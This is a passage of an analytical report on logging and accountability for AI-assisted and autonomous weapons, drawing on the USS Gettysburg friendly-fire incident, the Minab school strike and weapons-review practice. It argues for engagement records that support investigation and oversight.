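This assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, which may not be true under jamming. The ships should log the result regularly, with its likely error. If investigators know only that the clocks could differ by up to two seconds, they cannot determine the order of events from different logs whose recorded times are less than two seconds apart.

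Time zones cause larger errors. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places the USS Gettysburg's missile launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. on 21 December 2024, apparently in Zulu time (Coordinated Universal Time). Defense-Aerospace gives the same clock times as local, which would put the launches about three hours earlier. The Navy's summary dates the incident to 22 December, which fits Zulu time, because 11:25 p.m. Zulu is after 2 a.m. the next day in the Red Sea.

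### Four uses of the same record

Longo advises developers to ask whether a log is for debugging, training, incident review or evidence. Each purpose requires different data and rules.

| Use | What its users need | Who needs access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Fault codes, internal software states, exact versions | Engineers, including the supplier's | Until the repair passes its tests |
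| Retraining | Many sensor inputs with correct labels, including ordinary traffic | Developers | While the examples still resemble current conditions |
| After-action review | What each person saw, said and did, on one timeline | Crew, commanders and trainers | Weeks or months |
| Legal investigation | Unaltered originals, orders, limits, and a list of everyone who handled the data | Investigators and courts | Years |

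Of the uses for these records, retraining and legal investigation conflict most directly. If a classifier labels a friendly jet an "anti-ship missile", developers want to correct the label to retrain the classifier, but investigators need the wrong label because the operator saw it. Corrections should therefore be new entries that leave the original in place. Engagement records are also a poor training set on their own because they contain few of the boats and aircraft that the software ignored.

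After-action reviews depend on people speaking frankly. An operator who says "I approved it without really looking" gives the navy valuable information, but is less likely to say it if a prosecutor will read the transcript. Longo favours reviews that aim at learning rather than punishment. A navy could keep what people say in such reviews out of legal files, while making the machine data available for both reviews and legal cases. Hayhurst and colleagues would give both the commander and those who carry out after-action studies access to data from robotic wingmen.

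### What investigations have been able to establish

The inquiry into the Gettysburg incident shows how much investigators can establish from a detailed timeline. The ship fired at two friendly F/A-18s, hitting one, and targeted a third without firing. The Aviationist reports that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts, which the crew took for enemy anti-ship missiles. According to Air Force Times, observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

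Investigators could compare what the screens displayed with what the crew believed and what the commanders did. They found "expectation and false belief" that the identification system and data link were working. After the incident, the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system, apparently in response to the findings. But the public version of the report omits many of the conclusions, so outsiders cannot fully judge the remedies.

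An aircraft's recorder can be more precise. The U.S. Marine Corps investigated the loss of an F-35B, a crewed fighter, using data from the aircraft's crash-survivable memory. The data showed an electrical fault that disrupted some displays, navigation and communications. Twenty seconds later, at 13:32:26, the pilot raised the landing gear. Investigators also established that the standby flight display and backup communications still basically worked. Oversight of an autonomous weapon likewise needs records of both what a person could see and what the person did, although neither shows what the person was thinking.

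Such records exist only if someone arranges for them to be made. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the inspector general at the U.S. Department of Defense warned that the department might be unable to reconstruct its response to another major air incident. The remedy was standard recording of data, voice and, where possible, video at the main air defence and command centres.

On 28 February 2026, two US cruise missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October.

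The public has had to rely on leaks, which emphasise different failures:

- EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the Maven targeting software recommended the site, and that some staff trusted Maven too much.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the targeting platform displayed alerts about outdated intelligence and that officials ignored them.
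- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that staff missed an analyst's note and that military systems did not exchange data.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people rather than AI.

These explanations could all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If officers dismissed clear alerts, the software could require a second person to approve each dismissal. If the analyst's note never reached them, a second approval would not help, and the priority would be to connect the systems. A record of what each officer's screen displayed would help distinguish these two cases. The Pentagon may well have such a record, but the public cannot learn from it until the government releases the findings.

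### Reviewing weapons whose software keeps changing

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States has conducted legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish legal reviews from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and from testing, which establishes what a weapon can do. All three draw on the same evidence.

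That evidence can go out of date quickly. Forces want to retrain their models on data from the current battlefield, and even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They want the reviews to run alongside development rather than be cut short. Their main proposal is to place military lawyers and operators inside defence firms, where developers could ask them for advice.

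This could prevent expensive mistakes, because a firm would hear about a legal problem before building three more versions on top of it. But the firm would decide when to ask, so it might never mention the change that matters most. Engagement records would give reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on what the firm chooses to mention.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system with the state of its model and tying the weapons review to that state. If version 7.1 of a classifier passed the review but an engagement record lists version 7.2, reviewers would know at once that the approval did not cover the version in use. Systems that retrain in the field would need a new version number after each retraining.

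The AutoPractices Project recommends active review and retesting after selected types of update, and deciding before development how long a system may run without another review. A full review after every update would be excessive, since a new font matters less than a retrained classifier, though it could still make a warning harder to read.

Records can also speed up the retest. Engineers could run 1,000 stored radar tracks through both versions of the classifier. If the versions agree on 970, reviewers can start with the 30 where they differ. They should also sample the other 970, because both versions may make the same mistake. Reviewers would learn little from this test about new decoys or how operators will respond to a different pattern of errors, so they would still need part of the trial with human operators.

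### Objections to keeping detailed records

An enemy who captures a drone could read its log, including how far its camera can see and which limits it must obey. Encryption is the usual protection. The drone can encrypt each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the decryption key stays ashore. *Agent Flight Recorder* also describes a way to disclose single events without revealing the rest. The enemy might still recover whatever was in the drone's working memory, but that risk is probably smaller than the risk from capturing the classifier itself, which has to be on board for the drone to work.

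Operators may object that records put them under constant surveillance. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems in civilian organisations. Twenty-two per cent said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often by taking more care. Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described people changing data to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

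Military operators have less freedom to refuse data collection. Longo warns that data on workload or fatigue, collected to support operators, can end up being used in decisions about promotion or fitness for duty, and that consent means little in a hierarchy. Operators who expect to have to justify every disagreement with the software may also start agreeing with it. The best response is to limit what data the navy collects and how it may use them. It needs to record vetoes but rarely needs to keep operators' heart rates. Operators should also be able to see their own records, which can protect them, as the frigate's log would in the launcher case.

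Another objection is that the supplier may own the logs. The buyer can settle data rights in the contract, and Zhao suggests asking who writes each record and whether an auditor chosen by the buyer can obtain it. A navy has much less bargaining power if it waits until after an accident to ask.

A log can record an action without explaining it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for each decision, the relevant state of the world, the options the system considered, its justification for the one it chose, and the result. This works well for software that compares explicit plans, but a neural network that labels a radar track may have no justification to record.

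Investigators can still experiment if they have the original input and the exact model. They could add a friendly IFF reply to the jet's track, run the classifier again, and see whether the label changes. If it does, the missing reply probably contributed to the mistake. They cannot repeat the operator's decision this way. As Zhao notes, even a complete record of an approval does not show what the person understood, so investigators should interview the operator soon, before the operator's memory fades or shifts to match the official account.
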